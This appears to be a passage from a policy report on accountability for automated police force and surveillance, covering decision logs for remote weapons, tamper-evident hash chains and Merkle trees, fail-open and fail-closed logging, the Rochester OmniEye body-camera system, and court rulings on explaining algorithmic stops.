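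The state has to show that a killing met every condition, so gaps in the record are a problem for both the police and the victim's family. The table lists what a log would need to contain when a machine applies the force, as derived from each condition.

| Condition | What an investigator must establish | Entries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Whether the law allowed this weapon and this operator | Authorisation reference, operator's name and employer, weapon type |
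| Threat to life | Who was in danger, and who judged so | Name of the person who perceived the threat, what they saw or heard, and when |
| Necessity | Whether anything less would have worked, and whether the threat still existed | Warnings and negotiation, video as the operator saw it, times of command and effect |
| Proportionality | Whether the expected harm was justified, including harm to bystanders | Size of charge or weapon setting, people visible nearby |
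| Precaution | Whether planners tried to avoid the need for force | Plan and rejected alternatives, last moment to abort, medical help on standby |

In Dallas, the threat to life is easy to establish, but whether it was immediate is arguable. The gunman had killed five people, was still armed and could have shot anyone who approached, but police had him cornered and had been talking to him for hours. The log would need to show what he was doing in the last minute before the explosion, and whether anyone was then in his line of fire.

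RNDDH's *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), an inquiry by a Haitian human rights group, found that law enforcement sent two explosive drones to a gang leader's birthday celebration in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood on 20 September 2025. A birthday celebration does not obviously threaten life within seconds, so the authorities would need evidence that an attack was about to start from there. Other accounts quoted by Small Wars Journal disagree about the date of the strike and whether it killed three children or eight.

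Gang membership does not settle whether a killing was lawful either. Morris Tidball-Binz, who later held Heyns's post, said in January 2026 that states may not kill "on the basis of labels", according to JURIST's *UN expert urges US to review domestic and international lethal-force practices* (2026). He was criticising the United States, but the principle also applies to the roughly 1,180 people in Haiti whom the count does not identify as bystanders. Even the first row of the table is hard to fill in for Haiti. In *Haiti*, a response to UN casualty figures, Amnesty International asks the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. The task force also works outside the normal oversight of the National Police, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*.

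### Delay and the chance to abort

An officer with a pistol sees the person directly and can stop at almost any moment before firing. A remote operator sees the scene after a short delay, and the machine takes time to respond to commands. Let *v* be the delay in the video, *r* the operator's reaction time and *c* the time an abort command takes to work. If the force takes effect at time *T*, the operator can abort it only in response to events before *T* − (*v* + *r* + *c*). With a video delay of 0.4 seconds, a reaction time of 0.8 seconds and a command delay of 0.2 seconds, the operator cannot abort in time if the person drops a weapon in the last 1.4 seconds.

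To judge the operator fairly, an investigator needs the video as it appeared on the operator's screen, with the time each frame appeared. A sharper recording from the machine's memory might show a surrender that the operator could not have seen. The log should also state whether the weapon could be aborted at all. If it could not, the decision to use it has to allow for that.

The command and the machine's response need separate log entries because one can occur without the other. Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026) reports that an explosive drone went off by accident at a base in August 2025, killing two Haitian police officers. Il Post reports that three Salvadoran soldiers died while handling one of their own explosive drones. If a drone exploded early over a street, a log with only the time of the explosion would not show whether the pilot was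 reckless or the detonator was faulty.

Some of what the test requires will never be in a machine's data. United Nations guidance on less-lethal weapons (2019) says a report on any injury should cover the surrounding circumstances, attempts to calm the situation, the reasons for the force, whether it worked and what harm it did. A person has to write most of that. The guidance also says the duty to report deaths and injuries applies to private security companies doing police work, which would include contractors flying drones.

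### What existing devices record

Stun weapons have kept trigger logs for more than 20 years. The Taser X26, introduced in 2003, stored the time and duration of each activation. Later models also record when the user switches off the safety catch and store details of the electrical pulses, which help an expert judge whether current was flowing through a body.

Such data helped convict a British police officer. In August 2016 PC Benjamin Monk used a Taser three times on Dalian Atkinson, a former footballer, in Telford. The third discharge lasted 33 seconds, although the weapon stops after five unless the user holds the trigger down. Atkinson died, and a jury found Monk guilty of manslaughter in 2021. Monk had also kicked him in the head as he lay on the ground. The Taser could not record the kicks, and the prosecution proved them with other evidence, including bootlace marks on Atkinson's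 forehead.

A long activation can also look worse than it was. If one of the two probes misses, the weapon may run for its full five seconds without incapacitating anyone. Four activations in an older log could therefore mean 20 seconds of shocks or a series of failed attempts. An investigator would need to examine the probes, the injuries and any video to tell which.

Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose body-camera video shows a man dropping a knife at 21:04:10, and an officer fires a stun weapon at him 40 seconds later, at 21:04:50. If the weapon's clock is 90 seconds slow, its log will put the trigger pull at 21:03:20, and the officer will seem to have fired while the man was still armed. Later Tasers record the old and new times when software corrects the clock, so an investigator can work out the error, but only by reading those entries as well as the trigger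 entries.

Drones usually record their position, height, speed and the pilot's control inputs many times a second, with accurate time from satellites. In 2024, *Wired* used flight records from the police in Chula Vista, California, to map nearly 10,000 flights and found that people in poorer neighbourhoods were more exposed to the drones. About one flight in ten had no stated purpose and no connection to an emergency call that the reporters could find. Nobody could tell from the coordinates why those drones had gone where they did.

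An explosive drone also destroys whatever it carries, so the most important minutes of the record are lost unless the pilot's equipment saves the video and commands on the ground.

### Whether a log could make autonomous force lawful

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could not meet the test however well they recorded their actions. Judging a threat means interpreting tone of voice, facial expression and intention, and being human helps an officer do this. People may also behave differently in front of a machine. Someone who doesn't know how to surrender to a robot may panic, and the software may treat the panic as a threat. The machine would also struggle to talk the person down, which police must try, where possible, before using force.

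Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) adds that a machine with responses fixed in advance cannot keep reassessing a changing situation, as the law requires, while one that adapts to subtle changes in behaviour is unpredictable and therefore outside meaningful human control. Amnesty concludes that autonomous force in policing is "inherently unlawful", whether or not the weapon is meant to kill. Both organisations also expect a gap in accountability, because human rights law binds states and people, and a court may be unable to blame operators for something they could neither foresee nor understand. Even a perfect log would not close this gap, because it would record a decision that no person had made.

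There is a serious case for letting machines use force. Frightened officers sometimes shoot people who pose no threat, and often remember it poorly. A machine has no life to defend, so it could wait longer before using force, and it could store everything its sensors detected. Human Rights Watch accepts that police violate people's rights too, "sometimes egregiously", but replies that humans can respect those rights and face the consequences when they don't.

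UN experts have put more weight on control and accountability, without endorsing such weapons. Heyns told the General Assembly that states with technology that helps them moderate and monitor force have stricter duties to do both, and that monitoring may have to be mandatory in many cases. The 2019 guidance calls for "an appropriate measure of human control" and would allow remote-controlled or autonomous devices only if their ordinary use is sure to comply with human rights law. But Heyns also questioned whether unmanned weapons were lawful in policing at all. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* quotes him as saying that even a remotely piloted weapon "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do". Those duties include keeping force as low as possible and helping people in need.

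Of the requirements for lethal force, an immediate threat seems the hardest for an autonomous system to satisfy. If an officer switches on an armed sentry at noon and it shoots someone at three, the log can record who switched it on, but the officer had no threat to assess at noon. This is less of a problem if an officer identifies a gunman who is shooting at a crowd and lets a machine fire at him for the next ten seconds. A person has then judged the threat while it existed, though the machine might still fail to notice if the gunman throws down his gun.

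Whether better technology could answer the critics depends on which of their arguments one accepts. Human Rights Watch qualifies some of its doubts about machine perception with "at least at this point". Software that interprets a scene well would weaken those doubts, but it would not answer the organization's objection that a machine cannot respect the value of the life it takes.

Police could test the claims about perception by running a system unarmed beside human officers and logging each moment when it would have fired. As with the alerts at Holyhead, a short run without errors would prove little. Police would need about 3,000 error-free encounters to be reasonably sure that the error rate was below one in a thousand. Armed stand-offs are so rare that most of these encounters would have to be staged.

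## Keeping the log complete and hard to alter

A police force usually holds the log that would prove or disprove a complaint against it. After a wrongful arrest, someone with access to the database could raise a similarity score from 0.58 to 0.71, backdate an approval or delete a search. Software cannot reliably stop the people who control a computer from changing its data, but a tamper-evident log lets others detect the change.

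### How a hash chain exposes changes

The basic tool is the digest, the short string that changes if anyone alters the record it comes from. A digest stored beside an entry gives little protection by itself, because whoever changes the entry can calculate a new digest too. A hash chain makes this harder by linking the entries. If e(i) is entry number i and H is the function that calculates digests, then the entry's digest is

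h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)).

Each digest depends on its own entry and on the previous digest, and so on every entry back to the start of the log.

Suppose a log has 500 entries and somebody raises the score in entry 212. The stored digest for that entry no longer matches. If they replace it, the digest for entry 213 no longer matches either, because the system calculated it from the old one. They have to recalculate all 289 digests from entry 212 to the end. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, and the forged chain will then pass every internal check. To detect the forgery, someone outside the force must hold a copy of the genuine h(500). With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, that value is only 32 bytes long, but it commits the force to all 500 entries.

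The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the force sent it. If a regulator receives a digest every midnight, somebody could rewrite the afternoon's entries at 11 p.m. They could also delete the newest entries, since a chain cut from 500 entries to 480 is still consistent. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) studied a logging system for AI agents that periodically signs a summary of its entries, and found that up to several hundred new entries could be waiting for the next signature.

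Hash-chained audit logs go back at least to a 1999 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. Early designs generally relied on the logging computer being secure until an attacker took it over, and they protected the entries made before then. A log used in a complaint against the police may also have to guard against a keeper who was dishonest from the start.

### Proving one entry among a million

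*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a log design for cases where nobody trusts the log keeper. It uses a Merkle tree, an older structure that makes single entries much easier to check. The computer calculates a digest for each entry, combines the digests in pairs to make new ones, and repeats the pairing until only one digest, the root, remains.

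A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 rounds of pairing. To prove that a particular search is in the log, the force supplies the entry and the 20 digests it is combined with on the way to the root. A defence lawyer combines the entry's digest with the first of these, the result with the second, and so on. If the final result equals the root that an outside party holds, the entry was in the log when the force issued that root. Doubling the log adds only one digest to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove one entry, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

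Their design also lets a force prove that Friday's log contains everything in Monday's, unchanged. Without such a proof, the force could give the regulator valid roots on Monday and Friday that come from two different histories. It could also show one version of the log to the regulator and another to a court, so everyone who receives roots has to compare them.

Crosby and Wallach stress that these protections work only if somebody checks the log. A log keeper who knows that nobody will audit an entry can change it without being caught. A regulator who stores a digest every night but never asks for a proof would therefore deter very little tampering.

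### What an intact log can miss

A log can have an intact chain and still omit events or contain entries that were false when they were made. If a maintenance account bypasses logging, its searches never reach the log, and the chain still verifies. An officer can enter a false reason, and a device with a slow clock can supply the wrong time.

The name in an entry may also be wrong, because the system records which account made a search but not necessarily who was at the keyboard. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, acknowledges that a prototype for recording decisions about AI requests does not verify the user's identity or the time that the requesting program supplies. Smart cards and fingerprint readers make it harder to borrow an account. If an officer claims that somebody else used theirs, an investigator can compare the log with duty rosters, door records and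 the location of the device.

Records held elsewhere are also the best way to find missing entries. Beshane's prototype gives the user a signed receipt for each decision, which they can later use to demand the matching record. Police could similarly give anyone they stop after an alert a slip with the log entry's number and digest. If the force later said it had no such entry, the slip would be evidence that the entry had existed.

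### Saving the record before the action

A log can lose entries even when nobody tampers with it. Many systems answer the user immediately and write to the log a moment later, so a crash in between can lose the record of an action that has already happened. The remaining chain is shorter but still verifies. To prevent this, a system can hold each action until its record is stored on disk.

In the system that Shaw studied, an AI agent asks a decision service for permission before it uses a tool. The service applies the organisation's policy, adds its decision to a hash chain, and answers only after the database confirms that the entry is on disk. If it cannot save the entry, it returns an error. In a police version, a detective's query would reach the face database only after the log had stored it.

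Shaw made the system fail in 13 ways, for instance by killing the database, cutting its network connection or filling its disk. Over 70 runs, a separate program compared the answers that users' software received with the entries in the log. All 125,112 decisions that reached the users were in the log. As a control, Shaw turned off the wait for the disk and killed the database in five more runs. Seven decisions disappeared after users had received them, at least one in each run, but all five chains still passed verification.

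Saving the record first can cause the opposite error, in which the log contains a decision that never reached the user. This happened in 287 cases, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second limit at which the user's software would have stopped waiting. An auditor who finds such an entry in a police log might conclude that an officer searched for someone when the search never ran. The log therefore needs another entry when the search finishes, and an auditor should treat a permission without a result as unresolved.

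Waiting for the disk also takes time. Beshane's prototype handled 27,193 requests per second without waiting and about 242 with it, and the median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. In Shaw's tests, one organisation's log could typically support 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of them answered within half a second, though the rate was only 19.4 in one of the five repetitions. Extra processors help little, because entries must join a chain one at a time. Each researcher tested on a single computer, and Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it, so other installations may perform quite differently.

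Even the slowest of these results would be fast enough for most police searches. In the year to March 2026, British police made a retrospective facial search every 108 seconds on average. The Flock searches that the Electronic Frontier Foundation analysed averaged about one every two seconds across thousands of US agencies. Demand will be higher at busy times, and a number-plate network that logged every passing car might need many separate chains. But the time logging takes is a poor reason to let a search or alert run before its record is safe.

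### When the log fails in an emergency

A more serious objection is that a broken log could block an urgent action. Suppose a child disappears at 2 a.m., an officer has the suspect's number plate, and the log's database is down. A system that "fails closed" blocks the search, which keeps the log complete but could lead to the child's death. A system that "fails open" allows the search, perhaps without a record.

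Shaw's system has a less drastic way to fail open. Before the action starts, the user's device saves a gap marker, a note that the action is going ahead without a recorded decision, and later sends it to the main log. Shaw tested the fail-closed and fail-open settings with 17,810 requests while parts of the system failed. No request set to fail closed ran without a recorded permission, and every request set to fail open left a decision, a gap marker or both. Both appeared in 65 cases, because the service recorded its decision after the device had stopped waiting. An auditor who counted gap markers would therefore slightly overstate the number of unrecorded decisions. Shaw did not test what happens to the markers if the device crashes.

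The setting should depend on how much harm a delay could do. A search for an unknown burglar or for an address to visit next week can wait, so it should fail closed. In the tests, service usually returned within about a second of the repair, although a real repair could take hours. The search for the child should fail open. The gap marker should include the officer's name and reason, and a supervisor should review the search the next day, much as a superintendent reviews an inspector's urgent approval of live facial recognition.

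Officers might use the emergency route for convenience, or someone might deliberately disable the log to make that route available. Publishing the number of gap markers would help expose both. Forces should also check the default setting, since Shaw's product fails open unless the organisation chooses otherwise.

When a machine applies force, a command to fire can reasonably wait 16 milliseconds while the operator's own equipment saves it, but a command to abort should never be delayed for logging.

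### OmniEye in Rochester

*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers built some of these methods into a police system in Rochester, New York. The software analyses body-camera footage for training and review. It divides each recording into 30-second windows, and an AI model describes each window, sorts it into one of three categories and rates how unusual it is. The police department is introducing the system in stages and does not yet use it daily.

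Each recording has its own hash chain. The digest for each window covers the video file's digest, the window's position, the model's raw output, the processing time and the previous digest. It does not cover the field that records which software variant ran, so under the published formula someone could change that field without breaking the chain.

A second chain covers the whole system and records who changed what. When an officer corrects a description, OmniEye keeps the model's original and adds the old value, the new value, a note and the officer's identity. An investigator can replay the corrections to reconstruct the record as it stood at any point.

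The second chain also covers an AI agent that answers questions about the footage. In an example from the paper, a reviewer asks whether any officer drew a gun during a shift, and a search finds nine candidate windows. The agent runs the model again on six of them and drafts an answer that cites five windows. The agent did not re-examine one of those five, so the software removes that citation and the claim that depends on it. The log stores the question, the identifiers of the six windows, and digests of the new results and the final answer.

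The log identifies an account, not the person using it, so Keita and colleagues overstate what it can prove when they say an officer could not later deny making a correction without breaking a chain. The paper describes no digital signature or outside copy of the digests. Each case or batch of footage is a single database file, so anyone who controlled the file could rewrite an entry and recalculate the chain, or replace the file with an older copy. Sending the latest digest to an outside body every day would fix much of this at little expense. The log mainly records changes and the agent's answers, so an officer who only watches a clip may leave no entry.

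The chain also does not improve the model's judgements. Two people independently reviewed 500 windows, and one considered 278 worth reviewing. OmniEye had labelled 147 of those "Boring". The other reviewer chose only 59 windows, so it is unclear how many of the labels were wrong, but the chain would preserve the wrong ones too.

### Who keeps the log

OmniEye keeps its footage and logs on the agency's own hardware, partly because many police forces are not allowed to send footage to outside companies. Other systems run on the vendor's servers, which can split the log between the agency and the vendor. In a face-search service, for example, the police might have the reviewers' decisions while the vendor has the scores and software versions.

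The EU's AI Act allows for this division but does not settle who keeps which logs. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, but each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. A contract should therefore specify who keeps each part, how quickly the vendor must hand over the logs it holds, and what happens to old logs when the police change supplier.

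If the vendor holds the log, an officer who has misused the system can't get at it. But the vendor wants to keep its customer, and it may decide not to store some records at all, as Axon did with the original drafts of police reports. If the agency holds the log, investigators can get it more easily, but the agency controls evidence against itself. The best arrangement is probably for the agency to keep the entries, require the vendor to supply its part promptly, and send the digests to a regulator or court.

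It also matters who within the agency can read the log, because a full log reveals whom the police are investigating. The ICO's *What are the security considerations for logging?* advises UK forces to prevent users from altering logs and to let only selected staff see them in full. It also recommends periodic reviews to find unauthorised actions and unusual patterns. These reviews may deter misuse if users know about them. In its example, an ordinary user can see who last opened a file and when, while an internal investigator can also see which device they used. These controls mainly restrain ordinary users and outside hackers, so a force still needs the outside digests to catch an administrator who rewrites the log.

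### How long to keep it

The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period (European Commission, *Article 26*). Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, the six-month rule does not apply yet.

Six months is too short a retention period for many disputes. When a jury convicted PC Monk in 2021, the Taser data that helped prove the case was more than four years old. In England and Wales, people generally have one year to bring a human rights claim over a wrongful arrest and six years to sue for false imprisonment. If a case ends in a prison sentence, police must normally keep the relevant material at least until the prisoner's release.

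Privacy rules often require much earlier deletion, as with the 24-hour limit at Holyhead and the College of Policing's 31 days for false alerts. The AI Act creates a similar tension. If a court refuses to authorise a retrospective search, police must delete the personal data from it, including the face image, but still document the search in the case file.

Log entries can store digests in place of the data itself. Police can then delete a face image, for example, and the chain will still verify, whereas deleting an image stored in the entry would break the chain.

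However, a digest can reveal short or predictable data. The current British format allows at most about 1.2 billion number plates, so a computer could calculate the digest of every one in minutes and find the match. Beshane warns of this weakness. The usual remedy is to add a long random value, called a salt, to the data before calculating the digest. If police delete the salt along with the plate, nobody can test guesses. Until then, the digest may count as personal data.

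Sealed storage better serves a person the software wrongly picked out. The force encrypts the images and gives the key to an independent body, which releases it only for a complaint, an audit or a court order. Destroying the key later makes every copy unreadable. Until then, the images still exist, and a future law could let police use them for something else. Sealing also would not satisfy the AI Act after a court has refused authorisation, because the Act then requires deletion.

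With separate retention periods, a force can keep the less sensitive parts of the log for longer. The table gives an illustrative schedule for a false alert that led to a stop. A force would have to check these periods against the law in its jurisdiction.

| Part of the record | Who can read it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Face images and their salts | Reviewers for 24 hours, then only with the independent body's key | After 31 days, or when any complaint or case ends |
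| Score, threshold, software version and time | Supervisors and auditors | After six years |
| Authorisation, reviewer's decision and outcome of the stop, without the person's name | Supervisors and auditors | After six years |
| Roots and other digests sent outside the force | The outside body | After the last entry they protect |

If entries have different deletion dates, a force could delete an inconvenient one early and hide the deletion among hundreds of expired entries. Crosby and Wallach's design addresses this by attaching attributes to each entry, such as whether it must be kept, and summarising them further up the tree. The force can then delete old entries and prove that it removed none it had to keep. This works only if the entries are labelled correctly, so after a complaint, someone must change the label on any relevant entry before its deletion date.

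Under this schedule, the person would have 31 days to complain before the images were deleted. That is enough time only if they know an alert caused the stop, which is a good reason for the officer to hand over the slip on the spot.

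## How laws and courts frame the duty to explain

A decision log can preserve the facts behind a stop, but someone who wants those facts explained also needs a legal right to an explanation. That right depends on whether they are the officer using the software, a supervisor or regulator, the person stopped, or a court. It also depends on whether they want to know how the system works in general, why it produced a particular output, or what part that output played in the decision. Police have long had to justify their decisions, but duties to explain a particular output are newer and less common.

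### What an officer must be able to tell a court

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that reasonably justify a stop, and that a hunch is not enough. The case began in Cleveland in 1963, when Detective Martin McFadden watched two men take turns walking past a shop and peering through its window, about a dozen times in all. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, stopped them and found guns on both. The Court upheld the search. Federal regulations set a similar test for immigration officers who detain people for questioning. An arrest or full search requires probable cause, which is a higher standard.

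In Terry v. Ohio, Detective McFadden could not say exactly what first drew his eye to the men, but this did not matter because he could describe what he saw afterwards. Similarly, if a software alert leads an officer to watch a car and a passenger then throws a bag of pills out of the window, the bag may justify the stop even if no one can explain the alert. The case is harder when the alert is the only ground for the stop.

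Courts already accept some grounds for a stop that come from a computer. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy checked a truck's number plate, learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck, assuming the owner was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop eight to one. A judge could follow the deputy's reasoning because people usually drive their own vehicles, but a risk score of 87 gives a judge no similar reasoning to follow.

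Brennan-Marquez (2017) argues in *Plausible Cause* that this difference is decisive under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures in the United States. On this view, probable cause was never a numerical standard. Police must be able to explain why the facts they observed suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must have a chance to test the explanation. For most of history, making officers give reasons was also the main way to make them pick the right people, so nobody had to choose between explanation and accuracy. Machine learning separates the two because software can predict well without giving any reason.

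The argument then depends on what judges use explanations for. If they use them only to reduce errors, a sufficiently accurate machine could make explanations unnecessary. Brennan-Marquez thinks judges also identify the values at stake and ask whether the police have balanced them properly, which they cannot do if a decision comes without reasons. *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), a reply to the article, accepts this account of the Fourth Amendment but disputes the broader claim that machines cannot supply the explanations that legal authority needs. It also objects that the argument relies on a hypothetical device instead of a realistic picture of how machines work.

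### The case for measured hit rates

The legal scholar Max Minzner argued in 2009 that judges deciding whether to issue a warrant should consider how often the officer's earlier searches found what the officer predicted. An officer who is right nine times in ten deserves more trust than one who is right one time in ten, even if their applications are equally persuasive.

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a drug dog's good performance in training or certification can be enough for its alert to establish probable cause, unless the defence undermines that evidence. A dog cannot explain its alert, but everyone knows it is reporting a smell, whereas a risk score could depend on almost anything in a person's records.

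Good evidence also shows that officers' reasons can be worthless. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, studied New York street stops where police suspected that someone had a weapon. In more than 40% of them, the estimated chance of finding one was below 1%, even though officers had recorded grounds for the stops by ticking boxes such as "furtive movements".

Suppose software ranks cars on a motorway by how likely they are to contain drugs. In a trial, officers search 1,000 cars that it flags and find drugs in 600. Other officers choose 1,000 cars themselves, write down a reason for each, and find drugs in 200. At that rate, they would have to search 3,000 cars to find drugs in 600, and 2,400 of the drivers would be innocent, compared with 400 among the cars the software flagged. If a court allowed only the explained searches, officers would therefore have to search six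 times as many innocent drivers to find drugs in the same number of cars.

But an average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 850 of the flagged cars had made repeated night trips to a port, and 585 of those (69%) contained drugs. The other 150 were hire cars that had made several trips to the same hospital, and only 15 of those (10%) contained drugs. The overall rate is still 60%. A man who hired a car to visit his sick mother would be searched because of that figure, although the rate for drivers like him is 10%. If the police had to explain the flag, a judge would see the hospital trips and probably think of an innocent reason for them.

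Explanations are a good way to find out which groups' hit rates to check. Once somebody thinks of hire cars, for example, the police could measure the hit rate for them and stop flagging them. Explanations also need checking against results. A judge might approve a search because the driver "seemed nervous" without knowing that this reason had been right one time in fifty.

Better measurement cannot answer the objection about values. If the score rose when a driver regularly visited a mosque, the flag might still be right 60% of the time, but few judges would accept it. An agency could ban such inputs and test for others that stand in for them, but a judge reviewing one search would still have to trust that the ban had worked in that case. The safest rule is therefore probably to require both an intelligible reason and a measured success rate when an alert is the main ground for a search.

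US courts have not adopted such a rule, and the Supreme Court has declined to express probable cause as a percentage, but judges can still use statistics about groups in their reasoning. In September 2025, in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, the Court let immigration agents in the Los Angeles area resume stops that a lower court had restricted. The majority gave no reasons. Justice Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, relied partly on an estimate that about one person in ten in the area was in the country illegally, along with factors such as the type of work people did and where they gathered. The estimate alone would poorly justify a stop, since agents who stopped people at random would be wrong about nine times in ten. The case for the stops depends on how much the other factors raise that probability, which nobody had measured for the Court.

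### What European courts must be able to review

European judges have been more concerned with whether anyone can check an automated result. Under the EU's passenger data law, airlines send booking details to national police units, which compare them with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" for identifying possible terrorists and serious criminals. When the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the law in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), it noted that officials who reviewed the automated matches from 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of every six people flagged were false matches.

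According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, the Court held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them, or their weighting, without human intervention or review. The Court also objected that such systems are opaque. If nobody can discover why a program flagged a passenger, officials cannot properly review the match, and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court, particularly if they claim the program discriminates.

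Under the judgment, while officials are still dealing with the match, passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court, but they need not be shown the criteria themselves. If a passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

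It is less clear how far the ban on self-learning extends. A supplier could train a neural network, freeze it, and have officials approve each new version. The criteria would then arguably be fixed in advance, but the network would be just as hard to understand. The Court's wording seems to allow such a system, but its reasoning about remedies weighs against allowing it. The ruling interprets only the passenger data law, so it does not prohibit machine learning in other police work.

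Germany's Federal Constitutional Court raised similar concerns in February 2023, when it ruled on police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse used software from Palantir, the company that developed ELITE, to connect records from separate police databases. The court held that such analysis can intrude on people's rights beyond the original data collection because it can produce new knowledge about them. It warned that self-learning systems may depart from their human programming and become increasingly hard to trace.

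The court went further than ordering the police to explain each result. It required legislators to limit the data and methods or to set a higher threshold for using them. Police may use the most intrusive analysis only when there is at least a sufficiently specific danger to an especially important interest, such as someone's life. The conditions for less intrusive analysis can be looser. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

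The 2023 judgment changed the conditions for using this software but did not stop its spread. Hesse amended its law that July. Bavaria adopted rules for a similar Palantir system in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg followed in November 2025. The Society for Civil Rights, a German campaign group, has challenged the new Hessian and Bavarian provisions at the Constitutional Court, partly because it considers the thresholds still too low.

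### What police must know about their own systems

An officer has to understand an alert before explaining it to a court. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose product has none can apparently omit that part. The EU has postponed Article 13, among other duties, to December 2027.

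A British court has required police to find out more about their software. South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, in Cardiff in 2017 and probably again at a protest in 2018. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of facial recognition was unlawful, largely because its policies gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.

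The court also found that the force had breached its equality duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though there was no clear evidence that it was. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable, but it did not relieve the force of its own duty. Having an officer check every alert did not satisfy the duty either, because the force had to investigate the risk of discrimination before using the system.

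*Bridges* concerns the system in general. It did not give Bridges a right to learn how the software had processed his face, and in any case the software had not matched him with anyone. A force can satisfy this part of the judgment with good independent tests, such as those by the National Physical Laboratory, even if nobody can explain any individual match.

Regulators will also be able to get information about systems in general. Article 77 of the European Union's AI Act, as amended in 2026, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request any documentation they need from the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. That authority must obtain the documentation from the provider or deployer if necessary. For most police systems, the market surveillance authority is a data protection regulator.

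### What the person affected can ask for

Article 11 of *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), the Law Enforcement Directive, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless the law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. The only safeguard it names is the right to obtain human intervention. Recital 38 adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create rights by themselves.

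The word "solely" excludes most cases in which someone would want an explanation, because an officer usually reviews the output before acting. But in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a police risk score that officers nearly always followed. Review logs would then be important evidence of how often officers departed from the score.

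The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the most detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The scoring company told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was good, which seemed to contradict the refusal.

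An expert appointed by the Austrian court recommended that the company disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check that information, the company would also have to provide a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that this includes a genuine right to an explanation. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" and let the person understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. A company also cannot refuse to explain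 a system because it is complicated.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A police force could do this for some outputs, for example by telling a man that his risk score was 71, that the system flags anyone above 60, and that without an arrest in 2021 his score would have been 54. If the person arrested was someone else with the same name, he would know what to challenge. The method is less useful for face matches, because telling a man that he would not have matched if his jaw were wider gives him nothing to correct.

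The phrase "actually applied" means the explanation must be faithful, not just plausible. A company that described a simplified model while using another would fail this test. The woman would have trouble proving the mismatch, though, because the Court did not require the company to give her everything she would need to reproduce the score.

The judgment does not directly bind police, because the GDPR generally excludes their work on criminal offences. The Directive gives people access to their personal data and to information such as the purpose of the processing and the recipients, but omits the GDPR's reference to the logic involved. A lawyer could argue that the "appropriate safeguards" in Article 11 must include an explanation, because recital 38 uses almost the same words as the GDPR recital that the Court relied on. The obvious reply is that the legislators considered both texts together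 and put the right to information about the logic only in the GDPR.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act fits police decisions better. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can apply even when an officer has reviewed that output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

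After a mistaken stop, a police force might explain that its software matched the person with a man wanted for robbery, that an operator compared the images, and that an officer stopped the person to check their identity. This would tell the person what part the match played, but not why the software found the faces similar, which Article 86 does not clearly require the force to explain.

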